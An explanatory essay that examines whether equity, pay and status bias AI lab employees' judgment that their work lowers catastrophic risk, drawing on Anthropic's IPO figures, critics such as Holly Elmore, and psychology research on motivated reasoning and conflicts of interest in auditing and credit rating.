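# Whether financial and status stakes undermine AI lab insiders' judgment that their work reduces risk

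## What is the argument, and how much do insiders have at stake?

A handful of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Many of the people who lead or work for these companies (insiders) think the technology could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. They usually justify building it by arguing that somebody would build it anyway, and that the danger is smaller if careful people are among the leading developers.

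Critics reply that insiders have a large stake in the belief that their work reduces risk, because they have shares, salaries, and a status that few other jobs offer. They argue that this stake makes insiders poor judges of the belief, however sincerely they hold it. Some go further and conclude that insiders should leave the question to people who have nothing to gain from the answer.

Insiders themselves say the risks are large. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry, thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay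 for safety, even though such warnings are partly a legal precaution and might be expected to overstate the danger.

### The claim that taking part lowers the risk

Anthropic makes the claim most openly. Seven people left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful lab's commercial success forces its rivals to compete on safety too. Amodei made a more geopolitical version of the argument in a September 2026 essay, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He wrote that abstaining either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", while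 building too fast is "reckless".

The claim is that the chance of catastrophe is smaller with the company in the race (R₁) than without it (R₀). Nobody can observe a world where the company stayed out of the race.

Estimating R₀ requires guessing who would have led instead and how careful they would have been. It also requires guessing whether Anthropic's founders would have made OpenAI more careful if they had stayed, and how much slower everyone would have moved with one fewer competitor. R₁ also depends on guesses, mainly about whether rivals copy a careful lab's precautions or only try to match its speed. If R₀ and R₁ are close, a small error in any of these guesses can reverse the answer.

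People also make the claim about individual employees, comparing them with whoever the lab would have hired instead. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) wrote that a single employee might help by steering the company at a critical moment, doing well-funded safety research, changing colleagues' minds or being in a position to warn governments. The commenter added that these benefits don't necessarily outweigh the downsides.

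### Holly Elmore's case against joining

That list was a reply to Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and is one of the labs' bluntest critics. Elmore (2025) wrote in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* that anyone who works at a frontier lab hoping to influence it is "deluded" and should quit.

She did not always think so. In 2016 she favoured placing safety-minded people at OpenAI because a small company's culture was still open to influence. She says this changed around the release of ChatGPT, when the product became extremely valuable and the race began in earnest. In her view, one newcomer among a thousand employees will not change a company that has duties to its investors. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. She thinks the worst effect is that people who work at labs, want to work at them, or have friends there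 stop warning the public. According to *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*, when Joe Carlsmith, a prominent researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, announced in late 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she posted only the word "Sellout".

There are two arguments in Elmore's post, and it helps to pull them apart. One is about effects. A commenter called Jason asked her what would happen if all the safety-minded staff walked out together. Almost nothing would change at the labs, she answered, because the companies follow their own agenda whoever fills the jobs. If she's right about that, the insiders' claim fails on its merits and nobody needs to ask about their motives. (Another reader wondered why the labs pay so much for people who make no difference. A third pointed out that an employee can be very useful to a company's revenue and useless to its safety.)

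Her other argument is that working at a lab changes what a person is able to believe. Jason made this point more precisely than she did, without taking a view on whether anyone should quit. He suggested that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige shape their beliefs, and overestimate how much they influence others compared with how much others influence them. He added that influence given and received must balance across a whole group, but he suspected that nearly everyone thinks they give more than they receive.

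Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, disagreed with Elmore. Judging by the people he knew, corruption did not seem inevitable to him, and he thought the pressure to keep quiet was stronger for people looking for jobs in AI policy than for people dealing with the labs. Both he and Elmore offered only impressions on this point.

### What makes an interest a conflict

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, then the medical arm of the US National Academies. The report defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence "professional judgment or actions regarding a primary interest". In medicine, primary interests include patients' welfare and the integrity of research. Besides money, secondary interests include professional advancement, recognition for personal achievement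 and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues, according to the report as quoted in Columbia University's teaching page *Conflict of Interest*.

A conflict of interest is a risk that judgment will be biased, whether or not it actually is. A surgeon who buys shares in the maker of a hip implant has a conflict from that day on, even if every implant she goes on to choose is the right one. Saying that lab insiders have a conflict of interest therefore describes their position without accusing them of anything.

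Anthropic has put in writing a primary interest for people who build AI models. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public, the company commits to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit and to balancing that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. An engineer at Meta works under no such charter, but anyone there who claims to be lowering the risk has also stated a primary interest and can be held to it.

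Conflicts also vary in degree. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a critique of how one medical society wrote its treatment advice, sets out the Institute's tests. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the tie to the company is more extensive, and the person has more discretion. The conflict is more serious when, among other things, the primary interest is more valuable. Lab insiders score high on nearly all of these tests. The sums are large, as the figures below show, and employment is about as extensive as commercial ties get. The primary interest, on Amodei's own numbers, includes everyone's survival. Discretion varies among insiders, since a founder has a great deal of it and a junior engineer has little.

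### The argument, step by step

Few critics lay out the whole argument, but it needs something like these steps:

1. Insiders have large stakes, in money and in standing, in the answer to whether their work lowers the risk.
2. Stakes like these distort the judgment of honest people as well as dishonest ones.
3. The question of a lab's net effect on risk is especially open to distortion, because it turns on guesses that nobody can check.
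4. Insiders cannot correct for the distortion by looking inward.
5. Disinterested people exist, meaning people with no stake in the answer, and they can judge the question well enough.
6. So insiders should defer to them, adopting their judgment in place of their own.

If the first four steps are right, insiders have good reason to trust their own opinion less. But those steps don't show whether the lab lowers or raises the risk, because a lab could greatly reduce it even if nobody who works there can judge fairly whether the lab does.

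The argument still needs the fifth step to reach deference, and "well enough" has to mean better than the biased insider would judge. That standard is hard to meet, because someone who owns no shares but doesn't know what the models can do may be even further from the truth. Elmore skips this step in her own advice. She has already settled the question herself and tells insiders to quit, rather than asking them to consult a neutral panel about whether to stay.

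An insider can also accept the early steps of the argument and go no further, as Chris Olah did. Olah is one of Anthropic's founders and leads its research into the inner workings of AI models. On 25 May 2026, he spoke at the Vatican at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he said that every frontier lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitics, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He acknowledged that however sincere people at the labs are, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

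That grants the first two premises, that insiders have large stakes and that such stakes influence sincere people. Olah arguably granted part of the fourth as well, since he spoke of outsiders "who can see what we, from inside, cannot". But he did not grant the conclusion. He asked for "informed critics" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" to engage in a push and pull with the labs, which would listen to them but still make the decisions.

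Olah's admission probably did him little harm, so it does not merit much of the extra credibility that courts give to testimony against interest. He spoke by invitation, but Anthropic counted the appearance as part of a company initiative and published the speech on its own website, and candour suits a firm that promotes itself as trustworthy. He also left his own shares out of his list of pressures. They were worth about $20 billion at the price at which Anthropic went public six months later.

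### What insiders own

Frontier labs pay their staff partly in equity. This can take the form of options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance, or restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares at a later date. Both normally vest, or become the employee's own, gradually over several years of service. People who resign generally keep what has vested and lose the rest, so unvested equity gives them a financial reason to stay. Anyone who holds vested equity, including a former employee, benefits from whatever raises the share price.

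The figures for Anthropic are by far the best, because the company had to open its books before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83. They closed the first day at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, and slid to around $86 on the second, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. On 24 November they dropped below the offer price, which gave Dina (2026) the headline *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. By the close on 4 December they were back at $91.88, after a rise of 10.98% in a single day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). (Reports of the whole company's value at the first close range from $1.27 trillion to $1.76 trillion, probably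 because some count options and convertible holdings and others don't. The price per share is firmer ground.)

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) estimates that, at $83 a share, Anthropic employees held $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. The average overstates what a typical employee holds because early hires own so much of the total. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If those are right, the median employee has close to $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. These are outside estimates based on a model of who owns what, and Fore gives a lower count of at least 400 for the group above $100 million. Still, nearly everyone at the company seems to have become a millionaire, at least on paper.

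Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and may sell another 35% once the company has reported its 2026 earnings. They must keep the rest for longer, which leaves more than half of a typical holding exposed to later changes in the share price.

Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic has been advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. These salaries are high, but a $10 million holding equals about 25 years of pay at the top of that range.

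The company's accounts give a rough sense of how annual pay divides between salary and equity. Personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Based on the September headcount, that is about $1.2 million per person per year, and the true figure was probably higher because the company was growing. Base salary at the top of the advertised range would cover about a third of it. Most of the rest is presumably equity, although it also includes taxes and benefits. But most of the $232 billion came from the rise in the share price. Employees can buy shares through their options at an average price of $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 on the day of the listing.

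The seven founders have much larger stakes. Each owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. Each stake was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price and $22 billion at the price on 4 December. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Public figures for the other labs are less complete. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that OpenAI said in March 2026 it was worth $852 billion. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, so it has not had to publish a prospectus. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and roughly 400 of its current and former employees ended up with more than $100 million each. Many of them build rockets, so that number overstates what AI staff hold. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, is worth about $900 billion, spread across several businesses.

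Meta uses cash to compete for the same researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering members of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. The figure deserves some caution because he was talking about a rival that was poaching his employees.

For the first premise, this means that a dollar of equity ties its owner to AI more tightly at some companies than at others. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so postponing a model would affect their share prices much less than Anthropic's. Offers on anything like Meta's scale also let a well-known researcher move to another lab without giving up much income. But leaving the industry altogether, as Elmore recommends, would be expensive.

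### Standing, access and a sought-after job

When Elmore listed what would be hard to give up, she put "the prestige" right after "the money". Jobs at the labs are hard to get. Some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews, although the coaching company's founder justified the expense by the rise in salary, so this is as much evidence of wanting money as of wanting status. Once hired, people learn what unreleased models can do before almost anyone else. That early access must be hard to give up for someone who believes that AI is the most important thing happening in the world.

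Insiders also get a larger audience. Founders address the Vatican and attend meetings at the White House. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about ordinary researchers, as a reason to work at a lab. He thought a safety paper from Google DeepMind had far more effect on public debate than the same paper would have had from an unaffiliated group. He may well be right, and if so, a researcher who resigns gives up part of their audience. Resigning can also bring attention, though. Jacob Coxon made headlines around the world when he quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026.

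Scholars of research ethics don't all agree that nonfinancial interests amount to conflicts of interest. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that training, curiosity about a topic and a career in a field are part of being a scientist, and that treating them as conflicts is confusing. That seems right about a love of machine learning, which an AI researcher would have in any job. But standing that depends on a particular employer lasts only as long as the person believes, or at least acts as if they believe, that the job is worth doing. Employees also can't sell or give away their reputation as they can their shares. The founders' pledge to part with 80% of their equity doesn't reduce their standing, and may improve it.

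### What a delay would cost

Suppose that an Anthropic employee holds $4 million in shares, below the middle of the range. She backs a delay to a new model so that colleagues can test it for longer. The company agrees, and the delay knocks 10% off the share price. She loses $400,000, about a year's salary at the top of the advertised range. A 10% move is nothing exotic for this stock, which rose by more than that on 4 December alone. Here is the same fall for people with larger holdings, at the offer price of $83:

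| Holder | Value of shares | Loss from a 10% fall | Loss in years of a $405,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee in the example | $4 million | $400,000 | 1 |
| An employee with the average holding | $44 million | $4.4 million | 11 |
| An early hire | $100 million | $10 million | 25 |
| Dario Amodei | $20 billion | $2 billion | 4,900 |

Everyone loses the same proportion, but the employee's $400,000 might have been the deposit on a house, while losing $2 billion would not change Amodei's daily life. If he gives away 80%, as pledged, $400 million of the loss is his and $1.6 billion falls on the causes he would have funded. A founder who expects those gifts to save lives still has an unselfish reason to want the share price high, and that can also bias their judgment.

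Influence over the decision matters as much as the size of the holding. If the employee's support makes the delay one percentage point more likely, her expected loss is $4,000, which gives her little reason to keep quiet. A founder with the deciding voice faces the whole $2 billion loss. The financial pressure is therefore greatest on the people with the most say. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if a safety decision hurts profits, the share price reacts, and investors then have reason to pressure the company. That pressure would affect even leaders whose judgment was perfect.

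The example assumes that caution lowers the share price, but a delay that prevented a disaster could protect it. Amodei also said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure.

A catastrophe would also kill the employee herself, which gives her a selfish reason to back the delay, but a weaker one than it sounds. If she values her life at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use when they weigh safety rules, the delay would have to cut her own chance of dying by four percentage points to make up for the $400,000 she would lose. No single delay is likely to do that much. Many insiders, however, say they weigh everyone's lives, not just their own. On that basis, a delay that cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million would be well worth $400,000, because it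 would save about 8,000 people in expectation. Critics worry that the money biases her earlier, while she is still estimating whether the delay would lower the risk at all. If she concludes that it wouldn't, she will see no lives saved to weigh against the $400,000.

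## How can money or status bend an honest person's judgment?

When insiders agree that their lab reduces the risk of catastrophe, several things could explain it. Some may be lying to protect the share price. Some may have doubts and keep silent. Some may sincerely believe it, but only because money and status have distorted how they weigh the evidence. And some may have believed it all along, in which case they agree because of selection, since people who thought the lab was dangerous turned the job down or left.

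The argument that insiders should defer to other people's judgment works only if money or status distorts what insiders believe even when they are trying to be honest. Insiders who lie or keep quiet mislead the public, but their private judgment may be excellent, so they need to say what they think rather than adopt someone else's view.

When people who already believe in a lab's work are more likely to join it, the result is easy to mistake for distorted judgment. Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified to work at a lab, and 300 of them think its work lowers risk. If 60% of those 300 would take a job there, but only 5% of the other 700, the lab ends up with 180 believers and 35 doubters. About 84% of these staff would think the work lowers risk, compared with 30% of all the qualified engineers, even though nobody has changed their mind. To tell selection from distortion, researchers would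 have to question the same people before and after they joined, and ideally before they applied, because people hoping for an offer already have a stake.

Selection can fill a lab with people who overestimate its benefits, even if owning shares changes nobody's mind. An insider who held their view before owning any shares has a fair answer to the charge that the shares distorted it, but that doesn't rule out a selection effect. Suppose a lab makes no difference to the risk, and 1,000 honest people estimate its effect with random errors. About 500 will conclude that it helps, and the lab will recruit mainly from them. All 500 are wrong in the same direction before anyone has paid them. People who campaign against the lab will come mainly from the other 500, who are also wrong.

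### How motivated reasoning works

Psychologists call the process that distorts a sincere person's judgment "motivated reasoning." In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion accept it only if they can build a case that would convince a neutral observer. In her account, what they want biases how they build that case.

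Money or status can first bend an honest person's judgment during the search for evidence. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. The students led to value introversion produced introverted memories sooner and in greater number. They weren't necessarily inventing anything, but different memories came to mind because they wanted a different answer.

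People also choose how strictly to test a finding, using different rules for weighing evidence on different occasions. They can demand a large sample for an unwelcome finding but accept a striking anecdote for a welcome one, and each standard will seem reasonable at the time.

Finally, people have to decide when to stop looking into a question. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues argued that people's thinking "freezes" at different points depending on what they want, so someone who would stop at a welcome answer will look again after an unwelcome one.

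An employee who wonders whether her lab lowers the risk could reach a biased answer without ever being dishonest. She might remember the release her company delayed more readily than the one it hurried. She might count a rival's similar safety policy as proof of her company's influence, but assume that a rival that sped up after her company's latest launch would have done so anyway. And she might stop examining the question once the answer favours the lab.

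There are limits to how far motives can bend judgment. Students who had just endorsed a law restricting free speech were less opposed to it than other students, but they still opposed it. Extraverts who were told that introversion leads to success rated themselves as a little less extraverted, but still as extraverts. People are also more likely to see themselves as above average on vague traits, such as sensitivity, than on precise ones, and the tendency weakens when researchers supply a specific definition. So an engineer who badly wants a model to be safe will struggle to believe that it passed a test it plainly failed, but she can much more easily persuade herself that her company is good for the world.

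Insiders also have strong reasons to get the answer right, including their own survival, and many have thought about it for years. Kunda found good evidence that wanting to be accurate makes people think more carefully and reduces some biases. But it doesn't cancel the wish for a particular answer. In another experiment she reviews, students watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. The students paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about that person, but still rated that person more favourably than the other two.

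### Experiments that assign people a side

Researchers can rule out selection by assigning interests at random. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) did this with a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Participants worked in pairs. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knew the other had too. They then guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. After that, they had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement, and delay cost both of them money.

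The experimenters varied only when the pairs learned their roles. Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before reading the case, and others learned only after reading it and making their guesses. The pairs who learned their roles before reading disagreed more about the judge's award and failed to settle more often. In his lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) explains that it was designed this way because people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

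If that finding carries over to AI labs, it matters when people formed their views. A researcher who studied the risks for a decade before joining a lab is more like the participants who read the case file before learning which side they were on. A graduate who learned nearly everything about AI risk while working at a lab is more like those who already knew their side when they read it.

The result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found that people who knew their role first settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. Their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses fit the data, mostly favoured no effect. They still called the replication successful, which seems generous, though they did find that the fall in settlements was entirely explained by the self-serving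 way people weighed the legal arguments.

This kind of bias can appear quickly. In *Extension*, Spamann (2020) randomly assigned law students to one side of a mock Supreme Court argument. After 40 minutes or less, over half of those representing the petitioner (the party bringing the appeal) predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with under a fifth of those on the other side. Students playing the judges fell in between. Reminding the students that predicting requires more neutrality than advocating made no difference.

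The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from competitive debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments, where the rules assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, they judged how likely certain factual claims were to be true, such as that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone did the UK more harm than good. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

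Debaters thought facts that helped their side were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side would win in the other rooms. After an hour of hearing the opposing case, the gap was about 5 points for facts and 8 for confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no statistically significant difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts, but just as biased in their confidence in their side. Before the debate, the side they argued had no clear effect on which charities debaters chose to support.

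These effects are much smaller than those usually found in the laboratory. The debaters' beliefs about facts shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the original bargaining experiment moved predictions of the judge's award by more than 0.9 standard deviations, and that the replication's effects were about half the size of the original's. They suspect that laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed, and that journals prefer striking results. The evidence suggests that taking a side distorts honest people's beliefs, but usually by a modest amount.

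The debaters earned no money by believing in their own side. They wanted to do well in a contest that brings standing among other debaters, so the study is evidence about status at least as much as about money. The bargainers were playing for about $10. Neither experiment can show how a $10 million holding affects someone's judgment over five years. A fortune might distort judgment far more than a debating trophy does, or a small stake might already cause most of the distortion.

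The experiments also leave open what causes the bias. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because earlier research found that the bias persists after people give up their role, when they no longer have a motive. He thinks it more likely that people settle on a coherent story and then fit the evidence to it. Memory may also play a part, since according to *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, arguments that people make in one role come to mind more easily when they later judge the same question neutrally.

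Insiders would be less reliable under either explanation, but the remedies would differ. If the bias comes from money, selling their shares should help. If it comes from having defended the lab to recruits, journalists and worried relatives, it could remain after they sell their shares and leave the job. That kind of bias would also affect anyone who has spent years arguing that the labs should stop.

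### Why people miss their own bias

Self-examination often fails to correct for bias. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) explains that people can report what they thought about, but not the process that brought those thoughts to mind and kept others away. Someone who checks for bias therefore finds sensible reasons for their view and feels reassured. They treat this as close to proof that they are unbiased, but when someone else offers the same assurance, they look at that person's interests.

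The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. In a 2002 study, Pronin and two colleagues asked Stanford undergraduates to rate how much they and the "average American" showed eight well-known biases, including letting self-interest influence one's view of the greater good. The students generally saw more bias in the average American than in themselves. That alone doesn't prove them wrong, since Stanford students might be less biased than average.

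An experiment by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning provides stronger evidence because it compared predictions with behaviour. Students predicted that self-interest would have a large effect on other students' decisions, such as how many flowers to buy for a charity drive, and very little effect on their own. They were broadly right about other students but underestimated the effect on themselves.

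But observers can also overestimate other people's self-interest. Pronin and colleagues describe studies in which people overestimated how much a payment would affect others' willingness to give blood. In another study, workers assumed that their colleagues cared mainly about pay, but said that they themselves cared mainly about things like learning new skills. A critic who concludes that an average holding of $44 million must explain what Anthropic's staff believe could be making the same mistake.

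Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) report in *Creating Convergence* that bargainers they had told about it in earlier work expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves. To try a different approach, they gave the same motorcycle case to 98 MBA students and asked about half of the pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before making their guesses.

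Among pairs who had listed the weaknesses in their case, the two sides' predictions of the judge's award differed by an average of $4,676, compared with $21,783 among the other pairs. Only 4% of the pairs who had listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. This was one experiment with 49 pairs, but it fits earlier findings that considering the opposite view reduces several other biases.

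The fourth step of the critics' argument, that insiders can't correct the distortion by looking inward, therefore needs rewording. Asking "am I biased?" achieves little, but writing out the best case that one's lab increases the risk might achieve much more. The MBA students had an advantage, however, because all the weaknesses were in the 27 pages they had just read, while a lab employee has to find them first.

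### Why a lab's net effect is easy to misjudge

Motivated reasoning can sway judgment most when the evidence is consistent with several answers. Estimates of a lab's net effect on risk are an extreme case because they depend on guesses about what would happen without the lab, and small biases in those guesses can add up to a large bias in the estimate.

Suppose an employee estimates how much her lab lowers the chance of catastrophe by multiplying five guesses, each assuming the ones before it came true. The first column of figures shows what she would say with no stake in the answer. In the second, she makes each guess 15% more favourable.

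| Guess | With no stake | Shaded by 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is still a leader when dangerous systems arrive | 80% | 92% |
| It develops an effective precaution in time | 50% | 57.5% |
| It uses the precaution despite the cost | 50% | 57.5% |
| Its rivals copy the precaution | 50% | 57.5% |
| A catastrophe was coming, and the precaution prevents it | 20% | 23% |
| **Reduction in the chance of catastrophe** | **2%** | **4%** |

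Raising each of the five guesses by 15% doubles the estimated benefit from two percentage points to about four, because 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01. Nobody could call any single guess unreasonable, since the difference between 50% and 57.5% is far smaller than the range over which informed people disagree. If the lab also adds three points of risk by speeding up the race, she concludes that it makes the world one point safer, whereas she would have concluded that it makes the world one point more dangerous if she had no stake in the answer.

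Random mistakes would do less harm than a stake, which pushes every guess the same way. If each guess were equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, the errors would mostly cancel. The final figure would be off by about 15% or less in 20 of the 32 possible combinations, and all five guesses would be too high in only one. A stake can also bias a critic whose standing depends on the opposite answer. A critic who shaded each guess down by 15% would put the benefit at 0.9%.

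The 15% is only an assumption, and the debating study suggests a smaller number. Each side's beliefs moved by about 3.5 points from a neutral level of around 55%, a shift of 6% or 7%. Applied to all five guesses, that would raise the employee's estimate from 2% to about 2.7% or 2.8%, slightly less than the three points of added risk. But the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes. Auditors, doctors and bankers have real stakes for years, so they are a better guide to how stakes might affect insiders' judgment.

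Insiders also get very little feedback that could correct their judgment. Even litigants, who eventually hear a verdict, may not learn much from it. Babcock and colleagues thought someone would have to do worse than expected at trial many times before noticing the bias, and might still blame unfair judges. A lab gets no such verdict on whether its work reduces risk. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, its staff can credit their own caution, while critics can say the world was lucky.

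### An employee who doesn't notice the money

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic led to an online discussion about whether people in such jobs should accept equity. One Anthropic employee with shares replied that the money barely affected their decisions. They said that when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money, they didn't notice their shares influencing them and couldn't recall ever having thought about them.

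Another participant answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is weak evidence of being uninfluenced by it. Research on introspection supports this answer. Suppose 95% of unbiased employees and 90% of biased ones would say they notice no influence. A listener who thought an employee was 50% likely to be biased should lower that estimate to only about 49% after hearing the employee say so.

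The employee had expected this reply and offered as further evidence that pledging half of their shares to charity had been an easy decision, and that someone driven by the value of their equity would have worked harder to reduce their tax bill. The employee's arguments for costly measures are also some evidence. Behaviour like this deserves more weight than a report of not feeling biased. But it is better evidence against greed than against distorted judgment, because bias could still affect which measures the employee thinks are worth arguing for.

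The employee also pointed out that colleagues had set aside far more money for the same kinds of causes, so the employee's own shares hardly changed how much good the company's success could do. This makes those shares less important but adds a charitable reason to want the company to succeed, which the employee accepted was a source of bias.

Their main argument was that social surroundings shape a person's views on these questions far more than equity does. They thought that just living in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much influence as equity. They readily listed pressures on their own thinking, such as a secure and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being an insider.

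No experiment described here compares money with friendship directly, so "ten times" is one person's impression, though a plausible one. The debaters bent their beliefs to suit a contest even though no money depended on their side, and an employee sees their colleagues every day but may not think about their shares for weeks. Some of colleagues' influence is healthy. People who work beside good researchers hear good arguments and see evidence that outsiders don't, and changing one's mind for those reasons isn't bias. The problem arises when disagreeing is hard because saying that the lab does harm would mean telling one's closest friends that they have wasted their careers or worse.

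If the employee is right, the argument about money is weaker, and critics who talk only about equity have focused on the smaller problem. But the broader argument about stakes is stronger, because the critics' first two premises include standing as well as money, and the employee has given a good reason to accept them. Money and friendship also work together, since unvested shares give people a reason to stay for years, and most of the people they talk to during that time will be others who also chose to stay.

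One participant who accepted the point about friends concluded that people at labs should refuse the equity and also plan how to deal with the influence of the people around them. The participant added that AI pessimists should make such a plan too. A full-time campaigner against the labs may own no shares, but would lose friends, colleagues and a reputation by deciding that Anthropic had made the world safer.

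## What happens in other professions when judges have a stake?

Field studies have compared the judgments of auditors, credit raters, bankers and scientists with second opinions and later events. One team also changed who paid the judges to see whether this changed their judgments.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories that could pollute heavily must send the regulator a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports high emissions may lose the client. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants.

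About half the plants carried on as before. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were closer to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from the audits. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but when the readings were repeated, 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

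The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when working under the new one, so more honest firms signing up can't fully explain the improvement. The plants also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

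Nobody can say how much of this effect came from changing who paid, because the changes were made together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, and there are tentative signs that firms whose readings the engineers had recently checked became more accurate at ordinary plants as well. So the checks and rewards probably caused a good part of the effect.

The trial is strong evidence that a stake can corrupt what people report. It is much weaker evidence for the critics' second premise, that stakes distort the judgment of honest people. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, and some auditors apparently never took the readings, so they would have known that the numbers they reported were made up.

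Duflo and colleagues also saw their trial as a test of an argument by Max Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became far more truthful when their incentives changed, which is encouraging. But random assignment also separated plants from their usual auditors, so the trial didn't test whether better incentives can overcome a long and close relationship, and lab employees usually have a closer relationship with their company than auditors have with a client.

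### Credit ratings when borrowers pay

Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

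When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That was enough to save the average issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. In the final version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues (2012) report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a generous rating.

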